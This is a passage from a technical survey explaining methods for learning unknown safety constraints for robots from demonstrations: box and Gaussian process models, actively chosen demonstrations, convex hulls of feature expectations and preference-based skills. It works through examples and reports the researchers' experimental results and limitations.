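The algorithm always finishes for unions of boxes, and the recorded boxes then contain every consistent θ. Other families of shapes may need infinitely many boxes, so Chou and colleagues also describe a slower version that uses zonotopes, shapes built by adding line segments together.

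The tilt and reach limits t₁ and t₂ from the robot-arm example show how this works, although the evidence there came from a lower-cost trajectory. The data implied that t₁ ≥ 0.50 and t₂ ≥ 0.30, and that t₁ < 0.62 or t₂ < 0.48. Suppose t₁ can't exceed 1.0 and t₂ can't exceed 0.9. The consistent pairs then form an L shape. The largest box in it covers t₁ from 0.50 to 1.0 and t₂ from 0.30 to 0.48, with area 0.090. The rest of the L is a box with area 0.0504, so the total area is 0.1404.

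Chou and colleagues turn this region into a belief by placing a prior over θ (uniform in their experiments), discarding the values inconsistent with the demonstrations, and rescaling the remaining probabilities. This treats a demonstration as equally likely under every θ that makes it locally optimal, even if a much better route was available elsewhere under that θ.

The probability that a plan is safe is then the share of the region in which it breaks no limit. A plan that reaches a tilt of 0.70 and stays within the demonstrated reach is safe if t₁ ≥ 0.70. The part of the region that meets this condition has an area of 0.30 × 0.18 = 0.054, out of a total of 0.1404, so the plan is safe with probability 0.054/0.1404, or about 38%.

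This figure depends heavily on the assumed range. If the tilt limit could be as high as 2.0, the same calculation would give 73% from the same demonstrations. Chou and colleagues also try a starting belief that favours larger obstacles, which produces more cautious paths.

### Planning, bumping and replanning

The planner can look for the lowest-cost plan whose probability of being safe is above a chosen threshold, or for the safest plan. It can also minimise the plan's cost divided by its probability of being safe. Suppose the plan with a tilt of 0.70 has a cost of 5 and a guaranteed safe detour has a cost of 10. If the first plan has a 38% probability of being safe, it scores about 13, so the robot takes the detour. If that probability rises to 73%, the score falls to about 6.8 and the robot chooses the first plan.

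Calculating the exact probability is difficult when θ has many components. Chou and colleagues let the planner choose a few non-overlapping boxes of parameter values for which the plan is safe, and count only their volume. This total never exceeds the true probability, so any plan that meets the threshold by this measure also meets it under the belief. The planner may miss a lower-cost plan, however. When the dynamics or constraints are too complicated for this program, they plan with a finite sample of possible constraints instead, and lose the guarantee.

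As the robot moves, its sensor readings rule out more values of θ. A laser scan labels many individual points as safe or unsafe. A collision may reveal only that some point on the arm has hit something, which is the same kind of either-or evidence as a lower-cost trajectory. If no θ fits the new observations, the learner adds a box. The robot can also calculate backup plans in advance for places where its current plan might fail.

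In two of the three main experiments, the robot discovers limits by violating them. This may be acceptable when a violation means a light bump against a shelf, but not when the robot is handling hot coffee near a person.

| Experiment | Demonstrations | Unknown numbers | Measure | Belief planner | Other planners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor with an unknown load and obstacle | 1 | 7 | Average violations | 0.54 | 1.30 (sampled constraints); 9.10 (optimistic) |
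| Seven-joint arm beside a shelf | 2 | 6, then 12 | Joint movement, in radians | 8.19 | 18.24 (no demonstrations or box assumption); 143.31 (optimistic) |
| Quadrotor in a maze | 5 | 30 | Average control cost | 1.28 | 6.29 (guaranteed safe); 5.51 (optimistic) |

In the first experiment, the quadrotor had to lift a load of unknown weight past an obstacle of unknown width. It couldn't satisfy every possible constraint within its 30 time steps. The safest plan climbed over all the possible obstacles but risked exceeding the control limit. The optimistic planner avoided only a slightly enlarged guaranteed unsafe region and replanned after each violation.

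Chou and colleagues predicted that the first plan would succeed without a violation 69.10% of the time. In 500,000 simulated trials, it did so 69.05% of the time. But they drew the true constraints for these trials from the planner's own belief, so the close match shows that the probabilities were calculated correctly, not that the belief would match real obstacles.

The arm's two demonstrations revealed part of a shelf. The robot planned a path around it but hit an unknown box. No single box could explain both the demonstrations and the collision, so the learner added a second box, and the new plan reached the goal. With imperfect human demonstrations instead, the arm moved 7.78 radians and again collided once before reaching the goal.

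In the maze, the quadrotor could see obstacles up to two metres away. Its five demonstrations had shown that there were five obstacles but had revealed little about their size. The planner required the quadrotor to be able to see and brake before entering any uncertain region. Under a simplified model of its motion, it could therefore take a possible shortcut without risking a collision. The guaranteed safe planner took a long detour around every place where an obstacle might be, which made its cost almost five times as high.

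A smaller test shows how one collision can help determine whether distant states are safe. The boundary was a curve with four unknown parameters, and one demonstration did not establish whether some states on both sides of the space were safe. When Chou and colleagues calculated a backup plan for a collision on the right, every curve that remained consistent put the left side in the safe region.

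Update time depends mainly on how ambiguous the observation is. Adding a laser scan with 30,000 labelled points took 1.4 seconds in the maze. Adding one collision, with 300 points on the arm that might have made contact, took 30 minutes, because the program needs either-or switches to represent which of them did.

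## No fixed shape: Gaussian process constraints and chosen demonstrations

A tree's shape is hard to approximate with a few boxes, and nobody is likely to have a formula for it. Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021) don't assume a family of shapes in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*. They use the KKT conditions to find points on the unknown boundary and the direction the boundary faces at each point, then fit a smooth function to these points and directions. The learner again needs the exact cost function, and it estimates the probability that a state is safe instead of guaranteeing safety.

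### A probability distribution over functions

If we measure an unknown function at three points, infinitely many curves pass through the measurements. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over such curves. *An Intuitive Tutorial to Gaussian Processes Regression* (Wang, 2020) explains that the average of the curves (the mean) is the prediction, and their spread (the variance) indicates how uncertain the prediction is. At any input, the function's value follows a bell curve with that mean and variance.

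A formula called the kernel sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. The most common kernel gives two inputs at distance d a correlation of e^(−d²/2ℓ²), where ℓ is the length scale. When ℓ is large, the function changes slowly.

Suppose ℓ = 1, and before any measurement the function has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 everywhere. We then measure a value of 2 at one input. If another input has correlation r with it, the new mean there is 2r and the new variance is 1 − r². One unit away, r is about 0.61, so the mean is 1.2 and the standard deviation is 0.80. Three units away, r is only 0.01, so the prediction barely changes. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains that uncertainty grows far from the data because the possible functions differ more from one another there.

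If we had measured −2 instead, the standard deviations would have been the same. As Wang notes, the variance depends on where we measure, not on the results. With a fixed kernel, we can therefore calculate before taking a measurement how much it would reduce the uncertainty.

### Finding where a demonstration touches the boundary

The unknown function is the constraint g from the KKT conditions. It is zero on the boundary of the unsafe set and positive inside it. Chou and colleagues have no direct measurements of g, so they extract information about it from the demonstrations.

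The robot in the earlier example moves from (0, 0) to (2, 0) through (1, 1), with the sum of squared step lengths as its cost. At the midpoint, the cost's slope is (0, 4), so moving down would lower the cost. Stationarity requires a constraint to balance this slope, and none of the known constraints does. The unknown constraint must therefore be active, which means g(1, 1) = 0.

For a full trajectory, the learner solves a small linear program at every time step. The program sets the unknown constraint's multiplier to zero and searches for multipliers of the known constraints that balance the cost's gradient. If none do, the demonstration must be touching the unknown constraint's boundary at that step. Otherwise g would be negative there, and complementary slackness would make its multiplier zero. Because the demonstration is locally optimal, the known constraints would then balance the gradient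 by themselves, which contradicts the program's result.

The test can miss points where the path touches the boundary. When a path runs along a flat stretch of boundary, the same straight path would be optimal without the boundary, so the test can't detect the contact. At steps where the test finds no contact, we know only that g is zero or negative.

The next program finds the gradient of g at each touching point. It sets the unknown constraint's multiplier to 1 and solves for the gradient that satisfies stationarity. In the example, (0, 4) + ∇g = 0, so ∇g = (0, −4). This means g increases downwards, so the boundary is horizontal at (1, 1) and the unsafe side is below it. Only the product of the multiplier and the gradient appears in the condition, so the learner can recover the gradient's direction but not its length. Here, the true gradient might be (0, −1) with a multiplier of 4.

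The direction can also be ambiguous. If a known control limit is active at the same step, it may balance part of the slope, so the boundary could be tilted. Chou and colleagues check for this by searching for another consistent gradient that has a component perpendicular to the first or points the opposite way. They prove that if neither exists, the recovered gradient has the true direction, and they train the Gaussian process only on points that pass both checks. All these programs took 0.5 seconds to solve.

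### Fitting the process to values and gradients

The derivative of a Gaussian process is also a Gaussian process, so the learner can fit the values and gradients together. The gradients are essential because every recorded value is zero. If the prior mean is also zero, fitting the values alone would give a posterior mean of zero everywhere, and every state off the boundary would have a 50% chance of being safe under the model.

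For a single touching point in one dimension, with ℓ = 1 and a gradient of 1, the mean at distance x beyond the boundary is x·e^(−x²/2) and the variance is 1 − (1 + x²)e^(−x²). This gives the following values:

| Distance beyond the boundary | Mean of g | Standard deviation | Probability of being unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.16 | 99.7% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 88% |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 61% |
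| 3 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 51% |

These percentages are also the probabilities of being safe at the same distances on the safe side. The touching point is informative about nearby points, but three units away the learner's predictions are only slightly better than chance.

Demonstration states away from the boundary are also informative, because they are all safe. Chou and colleagues add a penalty to the training objective whenever the mean plus a chosen number of standard deviations is positive at one of these states. They can't require the states to be safe with certainty, because a Gaussian distribution always gives unsafe values some probability.

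### Planning with a chosen probability of safety

The planner grows a tree of possible trajectories from the start state, adding one state at a time until a branch reaches the goal. Before adding a state, it calculates the probability that every state on the path from the start to the new one is safe. It rejects the new state if this probability is below a chosen level, such as 90%.

Checking each state on a path separately isn't enough, because the chance that all of them are safe depends on how they are correlated. Two states that are each 90% likely to be safe have an 81% chance of both being safe if they are independent, but a 90% chance if they are always safe or unsafe together. The Gaussian process supplies these correlations, so the planner can account for them. The resulting probability covers only the listed states, not the motion between them.

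### Tests on a cup, a hilly map and a tree

An optimiser computed all the demonstrations. In the table, a false safe error is an unsafe state that the learner classifies as safe, and a false unsafe error is a safe state that it classifies as unsafe. Each cell gives the false safe percentage first. The buffered version classifies a state as safe only if the mean plus 2.33 standard deviations is at most zero, which corresponds to a probability of about 99%.

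| Unknown constraint | Demonstrations | Gaussian process mean | Buffered Gaussian process | Boxes fitted with KKT | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup wall, 2D | 4 | 0.004 / 0.022 | 0.000 / 4.7 | 22.6 / 5.3 | 52.7 / 0.0 |
| High ground, 2D (car) | 9 | 1.7 / 0.4 | 0.04 / 66.3 | 5.9 / 0.1 | 15.6 / 0.0 |
| Two boxes, 3D (quadrotor) | 24 | 3.2 / 1.6 | 0.1 / 87.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 10.9 / 0.0 |
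| Tree, 3D (quadrotor) | 25 | 0.6 / 0.7 | 0.000 / 37.8 | 14.9 / 0.2 | 23.4 / 0.0 |
| Obstacle in joint angles, 3D (arm) | 50 | 1.4 / 0.7 | 0.003 / 73.5 | 17.2 / 0.8 | 15.0 / 0.2 |

The car had to stay below a maximum elevation. In the 2018 test on hilly ground, the learner had a map and needed to find only one threshold. Here it had no map, so it also had to learn the shape of the high ground. It correctly attributed the curve in one of the car's paths to the car's dynamics rather than to contact with the boundary.

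Most of the remaining errors were inside obstacles, where no demonstration can go; the learned boxes, for example, were partly hollow. These errors matter less than errors near the surface, because a robot has to cross the surface to reach the interior. The fit also rippled around the boxes, because a smooth function can't match the sudden change of direction at an edge.

Adding a buffer for extra caution cut the car's false safe errors from 1.7% to 0.04% but raised its false unsafe errors from 0.4% to 66.3%, as the buffered columns show. Chou and colleagues see some benefit in this caution, because it keeps plans near the demonstrations and away from obstacles that no demonstration has touched, but they acknowledge that it may restrict the robot unnecessarily.

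When the obstacle was two boxes and the box method was given that information, it recovered the obstacle exactly. It did badly on the other shapes, partly because its solver ran out of time. Chou and colleagues stopped it after an hour on the high ground, where it used 20 boxes, and after six hours on the arm, where it used ten. The neural network, with five hidden layers and only about 100 touching points to train on, failed to fit the gradients.

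Planning took an average of three minutes for the car, 90 seconds for the quadrotor near the tree and two minutes for the arm when the required probability was set to 90%. The safety calculations took 70% to 85% of this time. All five plans for the car and all six for the quadrotor satisfied the true constraint. Eleven plans are too few to test the 90% figure, because a planner whose plans were safe only 80% of the time would still produce eleven safe plans about 9% of the time.

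### How the method scales

The box method's solving time can grow exponentially with the number of boxes. A Gaussian process avoids this, but its computing time rises steeply with the amount of data. Eriksson, Dong and colleagues (2018) explain in *Scaling Gaussian Process Regression with Derivatives* that fitting values and gradients at n points in d dimensions requires a matrix with n(d + 1) rows and columns, and standard methods take time proportional to n³d³. With 100 touching points, the matrix has 400 rows in three dimensions and 700 in six, which is still manageable.

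The greater difficulty is that the number of touching points needed can grow exponentially with dimension. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that the process needs dense coverage to reduce its uncertainty. Suppose the unsafe set is a cube with sides of 4 units, and we want touching points about one unit apart on its surface. In three dimensions, its six faces need 6 × 4² = 96 points. In six dimensions, its twelve faces need 12 × 4⁵ = 12,288 points, and the matrix has 86,016 rows. Storing that matrix would take about 59 gigabytes, whereas a learner that knows the unsafe set is a box can describe it with twelve numbers.

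Eriksson and colleagues propose faster approximate solvers. *A Tutorial Review of Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2026) uses gradients in the same way to study molecules and recommends managing the stored data in long searches. Both reduce the computation, but someone would still have to provide demonstrations that touch the cube in thousands of places. None of the constraint spaces in the table has more than three dimensions.

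### Why 99% is not a guarantee

With a fixed family of shapes, Chou and colleagues could rule out every shape that contradicted the data. A Gaussian process never rules out any value completely, so it can't give the same guarantees. Its probabilities are correct if the true constraint is a random draw from the process, which the 2021 paper explicitly assumes.

The predicted probability of safety depends strongly on the length scale ℓ. In the one-dimensional example, a state two units from the touching point on the safe side has a 61% probability of being safe when ℓ = 1, and 99% when ℓ = 2 with the same data. The learner normally chooses the ℓ that best explains its data, but these data come only from places that demonstrations have touched. With the larger ℓ, the learner would be confident that the state two units away is safe even if a second, thinner obstacle stood there.

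Researchers have studied this problem most closely in safe Bayesian optimisation, where an algorithm looks for the best settings of a machine while trying to avoid dangerous ones. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) points out that the variance describes uncertainty at one point at a time, while safety requires a bound that holds at every point at once for one fixed, unknown function. Most implementations set the width of the bound by a rule of thumb, such as two standard deviations, that has no theoretical support. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe, 2025) reports that the true function can go outside such bounds even in fairly simple tests. Valid bounds exist, but they need an upper limit on a measure of the function's complexity, and engineers currently have no reliable way to derive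 one.

Their alternative is to assume a limit on how fast the function can change, so that if a setting scores well above the danger threshold, nearby settings must be safe too. This wouldn't work for learning from demonstrations, because a demonstrated state shows that g is at most zero but not how far below zero it is. If g is exactly zero there, a neighbouring state could be unsafe.

### Choosing the next demonstration

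Paths that never touch the boundary add little to a Gaussian process built from touching points. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou use the uncertainty of the process to decide which task to request next. Ideally, the learner would search directly for the most informative demonstration, but it can't predict the demonstrator's path without knowing the constraint. Their algorithm, GP-ACL, uses an approximation:

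1. Extract the touching points and gradients from the existing demonstrations, and fit a Gaussian process.
2. Draw several plausible constraint functions from it.
3. On the boundary of each one, find the point where the Gaussian process is most uncertain.
4. Choose a start and a goal for which the best path is likely to press against the boundary at that point.
5. Ask for the demonstrations, add them to the data and repeat.

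Each function in step 2 is the current best guess (the mean) plus a random variation, which the algorithm usually shrinks to 0.15 or 0.3 times its full size. The functions therefore stay closer to the mean than true random draws would.

As an example of step 4, suppose one of these functions describes a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0), and the most uncertain point on its boundary is the top, (0, 1). The algorithm moves slightly into the disc, to (0, 0.9), and draws a horizontal line, perpendicular to the gradient. The disc covers this line from about x = −0.44 to x = 0.44. The algorithm places the start just beyond one end of this segment and the goal just beyond the other. The disc blocks the straight path between them, so the shortest path goes over the top of the disc and touches it at (0, 1). In three or more dimensions, many lines are perpendicular to the gradient, and the algorithm picks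 the one along which the obstacle extends furthest.

This works where the obstacle bulges outwards. Where its surface curves inwards, the algorithm searches along the gradient instead. Since the true curvature is unknown, the algorithm requests both tasks for each plausible function.

A request can fail to produce useful information. If the top of the real obstacle is at 0.8, the straight path at height 0.9 is clear, and the demonstration shows only that the states along it are safe.

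### Chosen tasks against random tasks

Qiu, Chiu and Chou compared their algorithm with one that chooses starts and goals at random. Accuracy is the share of randomly sampled constraint states that the learner correctly classifies as safe or unsafe. The unicycle is a simple wheeled vehicle with a four-dimensional state.

| System and obstacle | Test points | Accuracy, chosen tasks | Accuracy, random tasks | Errors, chosen and random |
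|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, first obstacle | 2,500 | 0.9996 | 0.9788 | 1 and 53 |
| Unicycle, two ellipses | 2,500 | 1.0 | 0.9912 | 0 and 22 |
| Unicycle, obstacle with a narrow waist | 2,500 | 0.9956 | 0.9492 | 11 and 127 |
| Quadcopter, hourglass | 27,000 | 0.9919 | 0.9423 | about 220 and 1,560 |

With random tasks, the learner already classifies most of the space correctly, so the accuracies look similar, but chosen tasks reduced the quadcopter's errors by a factor of seven. Most of the improvement was near the obstacles' surfaces, where accuracy matters for planning. The quadcopter's state has twelve dimensions, but the hourglass obstacle is defined in three-dimensional space, so the learner had to model a function of only three variables.

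The improvement was smaller in some other tests. For a point robot avoiding a rectangle, accuracy was 0.9762 with chosen tasks and 0.9692 with random ones. A rectangle has sharp corners, which a smooth function fits poorly no matter where the demonstrations are.

The test with the most dimensions used a simulated seven-joint arm that had to avoid an ellipsoid in the space of its joint angles. Qiu, Chiu and Chou also tested a physical arm with a real obstacle. They report that their algorithm was more accurate in both cases, but they give no accuracy numbers because a seven-dimensional space is hard to sample. For the simulated arm, they show three-dimensional slices instead.

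A single accuracy figure could also have been misleading. A seven-dimensional ellipsoid fills about 3.7% of the smallest box containing it, so a learner that classified every point in the box as safe would be 96.3% accurate. Separate error rates for safe and unsafe states would avoid this problem. Without them, the evidence that the method works in a truly high-dimensional constraint space is mostly visual.

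### Can a demonstrator perform any task on request?

In the simulations, the demonstrator is an optimiser that knows the true constraint and can solve any task. A person would have to put the robot into the requested starting position and find a locally optimal path from there. With a full cup, that means tilting it right up to the angle at which the coffee spills, which a cautious person is unlikely to do.

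The algorithm chooses starts and goals with at least a 55% probability of being safe under the Gaussian process, but one of its settings lowers this threshold to 30% for the start. Some requests may therefore be impossible, because the start could be inside the obstacle. An optimiser would find no solution from such a start, but a person would have to recognise the danger and refuse.

The requests are still less dangerous than deliberate exploration, because the algorithm never needs an example of the constraint being violated. They may also be more informative than asking whether a particular state is safe, which gives only one yes-or-no label. A demonstration that touches a three-dimensional boundary can give several points on the surface and the direction the surface faces at each one. But the approach requires an available demonstrator, so it can't help a learner that has only a fixed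 set of recordings.

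## Unknown rewards: building a safe set from convex combinations

Drivers at a junction want different things. One turns left and another turns right, and some are in more of a hurry than others, but they all try to avoid collisions. The methods so far that infer violations need the demonstrator's cost function, or at least a list of its terms, because otherwise they can mistake a preference for a constraint. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, learn shared limits without knowing what any demonstrator wanted. (A reward is a cost with the opposite sign, so a demonstrator tries to make it large.)

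The method doesn't require equations for the dynamics, and the demonstrations must be safe but need not be optimal. However, the unknown limits must have a particular mathematical form.

### Feature expectations

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A feature is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the state and action, such as 1 when a car is speeding and 0 when it isn't. A policy's feature expectations are the average totals of its features over all the trajectories it might produce, with later steps counting for less:

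**f(π) = E[f(s₀, a₀) + γ·f(s₁, a₁) + γ²·f(s₂, a₂) + …]**

Here π is the policy, E means the average, and the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. If γ = 0.9, a feature that equals 1 at every step has an expectation of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

With d features, each policy becomes a point with d coordinates. A constraint state therefore describes a whole policy here, not a single moment.

Lindner and colleagues assume that every limit is linear in the feature expectations, meaning that a weighted sum of them must not exceed a threshold. The learner knows the features but not the weights, the thresholds or the number of limits. Such a limit restricts how often something happens on average, so a policy can meet a limit on collisions and still crash occasionally.

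### Why a mixture of safe policies is safe

Suppose the two features are speeding and following too closely. One safe policy has feature expectations (0.2, 0.6) and another has (0.6, 0.2). Before each trip, a driver tosses a fair coin to choose which policy to follow for the whole trip. This mixture has feature expectations (0.4, 0.4).

Let ax + by ≤ c be any linear limit that both policies obey:

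1. The first policy obeys it, so 0.2a + 0.6b ≤ c.
2. The second policy obeys it, so 0.6a + 0.2b ≤ c.
3. Adding these and halving the result gives 0.4a + 0.4b ≤ c, so the mixture obeys it too.

The same argument works for any number of policies mixed in any proportions. It doesn't use the demonstrators' rewards, so it holds whatever those rewards were.

The points that mixtures can reach form the convex hull of the demonstrations. Any policy whose feature expectations lie in this hull is safe, even if it behaves nothing like the demonstrators, because the safety limits depend only on feature expectations.

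The choice of features is therefore critical. Suppose one demonstrator passes a tree on the left, another passes it on the right, and the only feature is the car's sideways position. A policy that drives straight into the tree could have the same average position as a mixture of the two, so the hull would include it. The proof doesn't cover this case, because avoiding a tree isn't a linear limit on average position. Adding a feature that equals 1 during a collision and 0 otherwise would exclude this policy from the hull, because every mixture of the two demonstrations scores 0 on that feature.

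*Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (2023) describes the hull method as unsuitable for the environments in its experiments and represents the safe set with a decision tree instead.

### How the hull grows

In the two-feature example, suppose the true limits are x ≤ 0.6, y ≤ 0.6 and x + y ≤ 0.8. Neither feature can be negative, so the true safe set is a five-sided region with an area of 0.28.

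| New demonstration | Shape of the hull | Area | Share of the true safe set |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.6) | point | 0 | 0% |
| (0.6, 0.2) | line segment | 0 | 0% |
| (0, 0) | triangle | 0.16 | 57% |
| (0.6, 0) | four-sided | 0.22 | 79% |
| (0, 0.6) | five-sided | 0.28 | 100% |

A demonstration inside the existing hull, such as (0.3, 0.3), does not enlarge it. The hull grows more slowly than the tightest box around the demonstrations would, but the box around the first two includes (0.6, 0.6), which violates the limit on x + y.

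Lindner and colleagues prove that no set larger than the convex hull is guaranteed to be safe without further assumptions. The true constraints could be the hull's faces, which would make any policy outside the hull unsafe.

In practice, the method doesn't add every demonstration. It starts with one chosen at random and repeatedly adds the one furthest from the current hull, stopping when the remaining demonstrations are all close to the hull. Leaving some out can only shrink the hull, so this doesn't affect safety.

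### Optimising a new policy inside the hull

Each flat face of a hull gives one linear inequality. After three demonstrations, the triangle's sides give x + y ≤ 0.8, x ≤ 3y and y ≤ 3x. Only the first is a true limit. The other two reflect missing data and would prohibit a driver who never follows too closely from speeding at all.

A standard algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning then searches for the policy with the highest new reward that satisfies these inequalities. Suppose the new driver likes speed but dislikes following closely, so the reward is 2x − y. The best policy in the triangle is at (0.6, 0.2) and scores 1.0. The best safe policy is at (0.6, 0) and scores 1.2. The regret is the difference, 0.2, and adding the fourth demonstration removes it.

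In both cases the best point in the hull is a demonstration. This always happens when the reward is linear in the same features, because a linear function reaches its maximum over the hull at a corner. With such rewards and an unchanged environment, the method does no better than repeating the best demonstration. The hull is more useful when the environment changes or when the new reward depends on things the hull's features leave out.

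If the demonstrations are optimal for linear rewards, the learner can also identify some unsafe policies. The demonstrator at (0.2, 0.6) could have chosen (0.6, 0.2) or (0, 0), so moving directly away from either point can't lower that demonstrator's reward. A combination of these moves leads to (0.2, 1.0). Unless the demonstrator was indifferent between all three points, a policy there would have scored higher, so it must be unsafe. This is the same argument as for lower-cost trajectories, except that the learner doesn't need to know the reward.

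### What the convergence proofs require

The regret can reach zero only if the demonstrations are varied enough. Lindner and colleagues assume that demonstrators are exactly optimal, that rewards are linear, and that new tasks draw their rewards from the same distribution as the demonstrations. Under these assumptions, each demonstration is at a corner of the true safe set, except in some special cases.

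A new task causes regret only if its best corner is missing from the demonstrations. If a random reward selects a given corner with probability p, the chance that k demonstrations miss it and the new task then needs it is (1 − p)ᵏ·p. Common corners appear early, and rare ones are seldom needed. If the safe set has N corners, the probability of any regret is at most δ once

**k ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − δ/N).**

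For the five corners in the example and δ = 0.05, 459 demonstrations are enough. Optimal demonstrations fall on a finite number of corners, unlike the safe samples on a circle in the opening section.

The paper also covers demonstrators who only tend to choose better policies, with probability proportional to e raised to β times the reward. Its bound on the number of demonstrations needed in this case is too large to be useful. With four features, β = 1 and γ = 0.9, the bound is on the order of 10¹⁸. The proof also treats a probability density as the probability of landing exactly on a corner, but that probability is zero when policies vary continuously.

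Feature expectations must also be estimated, because they are averages over many trajectories and each recording shows only one. Lindner and colleagues calculate how many recordings of each policy keep the violation of every limit below ε. For 200 policies, four features, four limits, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, their formula gives about 19,400 recordings per policy. The derivation omits the squares in the inequality it relies on, and correcting this raises the figure to about 48,400. With fewer recordings, the learner can keep only the points that lie in every hull consistent with the uncertainty in the estimates, and this set may be empty.

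### The cost of dimension

A convex hull needs at least d + 1 points to enclose any volume in d dimensions, just as a triangle needs three points to enclose an area in the plane. In ten dimensions, a hull of ten or fewer points is flat, so an arbitrarily small change to a policy's feature expectations can move them outside the hull.

In the two-feature example, the first two demonstrations certify a policy with feature values (0.4, 0.4) as safe, but not one with (0.39, 0.39), even though the latter speeds less and keeps a greater distance. This is because the learner has no information that lower feature values are safer. To make flat hulls usable, Lindner and colleagues build the hull in the lower-dimensional space that the data span and allow a small tolerance in the other directions. The tolerance gives the optimiser some room, but the proof of safety doesn't cover policies that rely on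 it.

In ten dimensions, the convex hull of eleven demonstrations can cover very little of the true safe set. Suppose the safe set is a cube with sides of length 1, and the demonstrations are at one corner and its ten neighbouring corners. Their hull fills 1/10! of the cube, or about one part in 3.6 million. The whole cube has 1,024 corners, for which the convergence formula with δ = 0.05 gives about 203,000 demonstrations. A learner that knew the safe set was a box could recover it from two opposite corners.

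Lindner and colleagues tested the effect of dimension in a simplified one-state problem whose features were the coordinates of the action. Every policy from the hull was safe across 100 random trials per setting. The method needed more demonstrations as the number of features grew, but the number of true limits made no noticeable difference.

### Tests on grids and at a junction

The main experiments compare the hull with three versions of inverse reinforcement learning and an idealised imitation method. The first version infers a separate reward for each demonstration and averages the rewards, the second learns a penalty shared by all the demonstrators, and the third does the same but is given the true rewards. The imitation method stores the demonstrators' exact policies and picks the best one for each new task.

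The first tests used 10 × 10 grids with 20 goal cells, 10 cells that the agent could visit only a limited number of times, and four limits. Over 100 random trials, the hull method always returned safe policies and approached the best safe reward as demonstrations accumulated. None of the inverse reinforcement learning methods learned safe policies, even when given the true rewards.

When only the goals changed, imitation matched the hull method exactly, as expected for linear rewards. Imitation became unsafe when the environment changed from 20% random actions to none. The hull method stayed safe because its inequalities apply to the new policy's feature expectations under any dynamics.

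The second set of tests used a driving simulator with a four-way junction. Four limits restricted speeding, driving too close, collisions and leaving the road, with thresholds of 0.2, 0.2, 0.05 and 0.1. An optimiser produced the demonstrations, and Lindner and colleagues ran each test with five random seeds. The results were as follows:

- **Same tasks and environment.** The hull method was safe and earned high rewards after about 200 demonstrations. Imitation earned more, partly because it didn't have to search for a policy.
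- **New task.** The demonstrators only turned left or right, and the new car had to go straight. The hull method succeeded, while imitation had no suitable policy to copy.
- **New environment.** The other cars changed from defensive to aggressive driving. The hull method stayed safe and imitation didn't.

Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes, since these also lowered the reward, but it ignored speed limits and safe distances when they conflicted with the reward. When the hull was small, the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside it, so the car stood still before the junction, which was safe but earned no reward. Someone had to supply this fallback, so those safe results don't come from the learned constraint.

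The success at going straight also depended on the choice of features. The simulator has nine, including one for each direction of travel, but Lindner and colleagues built the hull from only the four that the true limits used. With all nine, the feature for going straight would be zero in every mixture of left and right turns, so the hull would exclude the new task. They acknowledge that using all the features would require more, and more diverse, demonstrations. Using only four avoided that requirement, but it also gave the learner information about which features the limits involved.

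### Separating demonstrators by preference

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, estimate the demonstrators' rewards along with the constraint. They assume a fixed number of demonstrator types, each with its own reward weights, and a set of forbidden grid cells common to all. Nobody labels which type produced which trajectory. The algorithm repeats three steps:

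1. Estimate the probability that each trajectory came from each type.
2. Adjust each type's reward weights to fit its likely trajectories.
3. Among the cells that no trajectory visited, forbid the one that makes the demonstrations most probable. Continue until the improvement falls below a threshold.

For example, suppose two routes have equal rewards and every demonstrator takes the first. If both are allowed, the model gives each route a probability of 1/2. Forbidding a cell on the second route raises the first route's probability to 1, which increases the average log-likelihood by ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The new constraint would be accepted with a threshold of 0.05 but not with a threshold of 2.

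Forbidding an unvisited cell never makes the demonstrations less probable, because it only removes alternatives, so only the threshold stops the algorithm from forbidding every unvisited cell that a possible route crosses. Unlike the hull, the result has no guarantee, and in one test the algorithm marked ordinary cells as forbidden because no demonstrator had visited them.

Shah and colleagues tested the method on demonstrators who preferred grass or rocks and could not enter water. On a 5 × 5 grid, its mean squared error was 0.027, or about two-thirds of a cell. An earlier likelihood method had an error of 0.25, and a neural method that also relies on a known reward had 0.36.

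Separating the demonstrators seems to explain little of this improvement. When Shah and colleagues repeated the test with one type instead of two, the average error over 50 trials rose from 0.0233 to 0.0267, a small change compared with the variation between trials. Their method also requires the number of types as an input. Because it handles cells individually, it has the same problem with dimension as the 2018 grid method.

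### Reusing skills from people who disagree

Comparisons between trajectories are another source of data. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) assumes that each rater has a personal goal but that all raters apply the same penalty K to every unsafe action. It aims to use their comparisons to make an agent safe on a new task whose reward ignores safety.

Learning one reward from all the comparisons and adding it to the new task's reward can pull the agent away from that task. Lin and Brown prove that with enough data and a large enough K, the learned reward ranks every safe trajectory above every unsafe one, but it also includes the raters' personal goals. If one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the learned reward ranks all trajectories exactly as that group does.

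Lin and Brown therefore combine behaviours instead of rewards. One neural network infers a short code from each rater's comparisons, and a second learns a skill for each code, meaning a policy that the rater would like. For a new task, a high-level policy chooses which skill to use at each step and maximises only the new reward. A penalty discourages it from choosing skills whose codes are unlike those in the data.

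Switching between skills differs from the coin toss in the convex-hull argument because the agent can change policy during a trajectory. If one skill uses its whole speeding budget early in a trip and another uses its budget late, an agent that switches from the first to the second could use both budgets. Lin and Brown avoid this problem by considering actions that are always forbidden. Their proof that switching is safe requires every skill to be optimal for its learned reward. In practice, each skill must be optimal even in states it would never have reached by itself.

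They tested two versions on six simulated movement tasks. The table gives the average task reward relative to a method given the true safety signal, and the average safety cost relative to training on the task reward alone.

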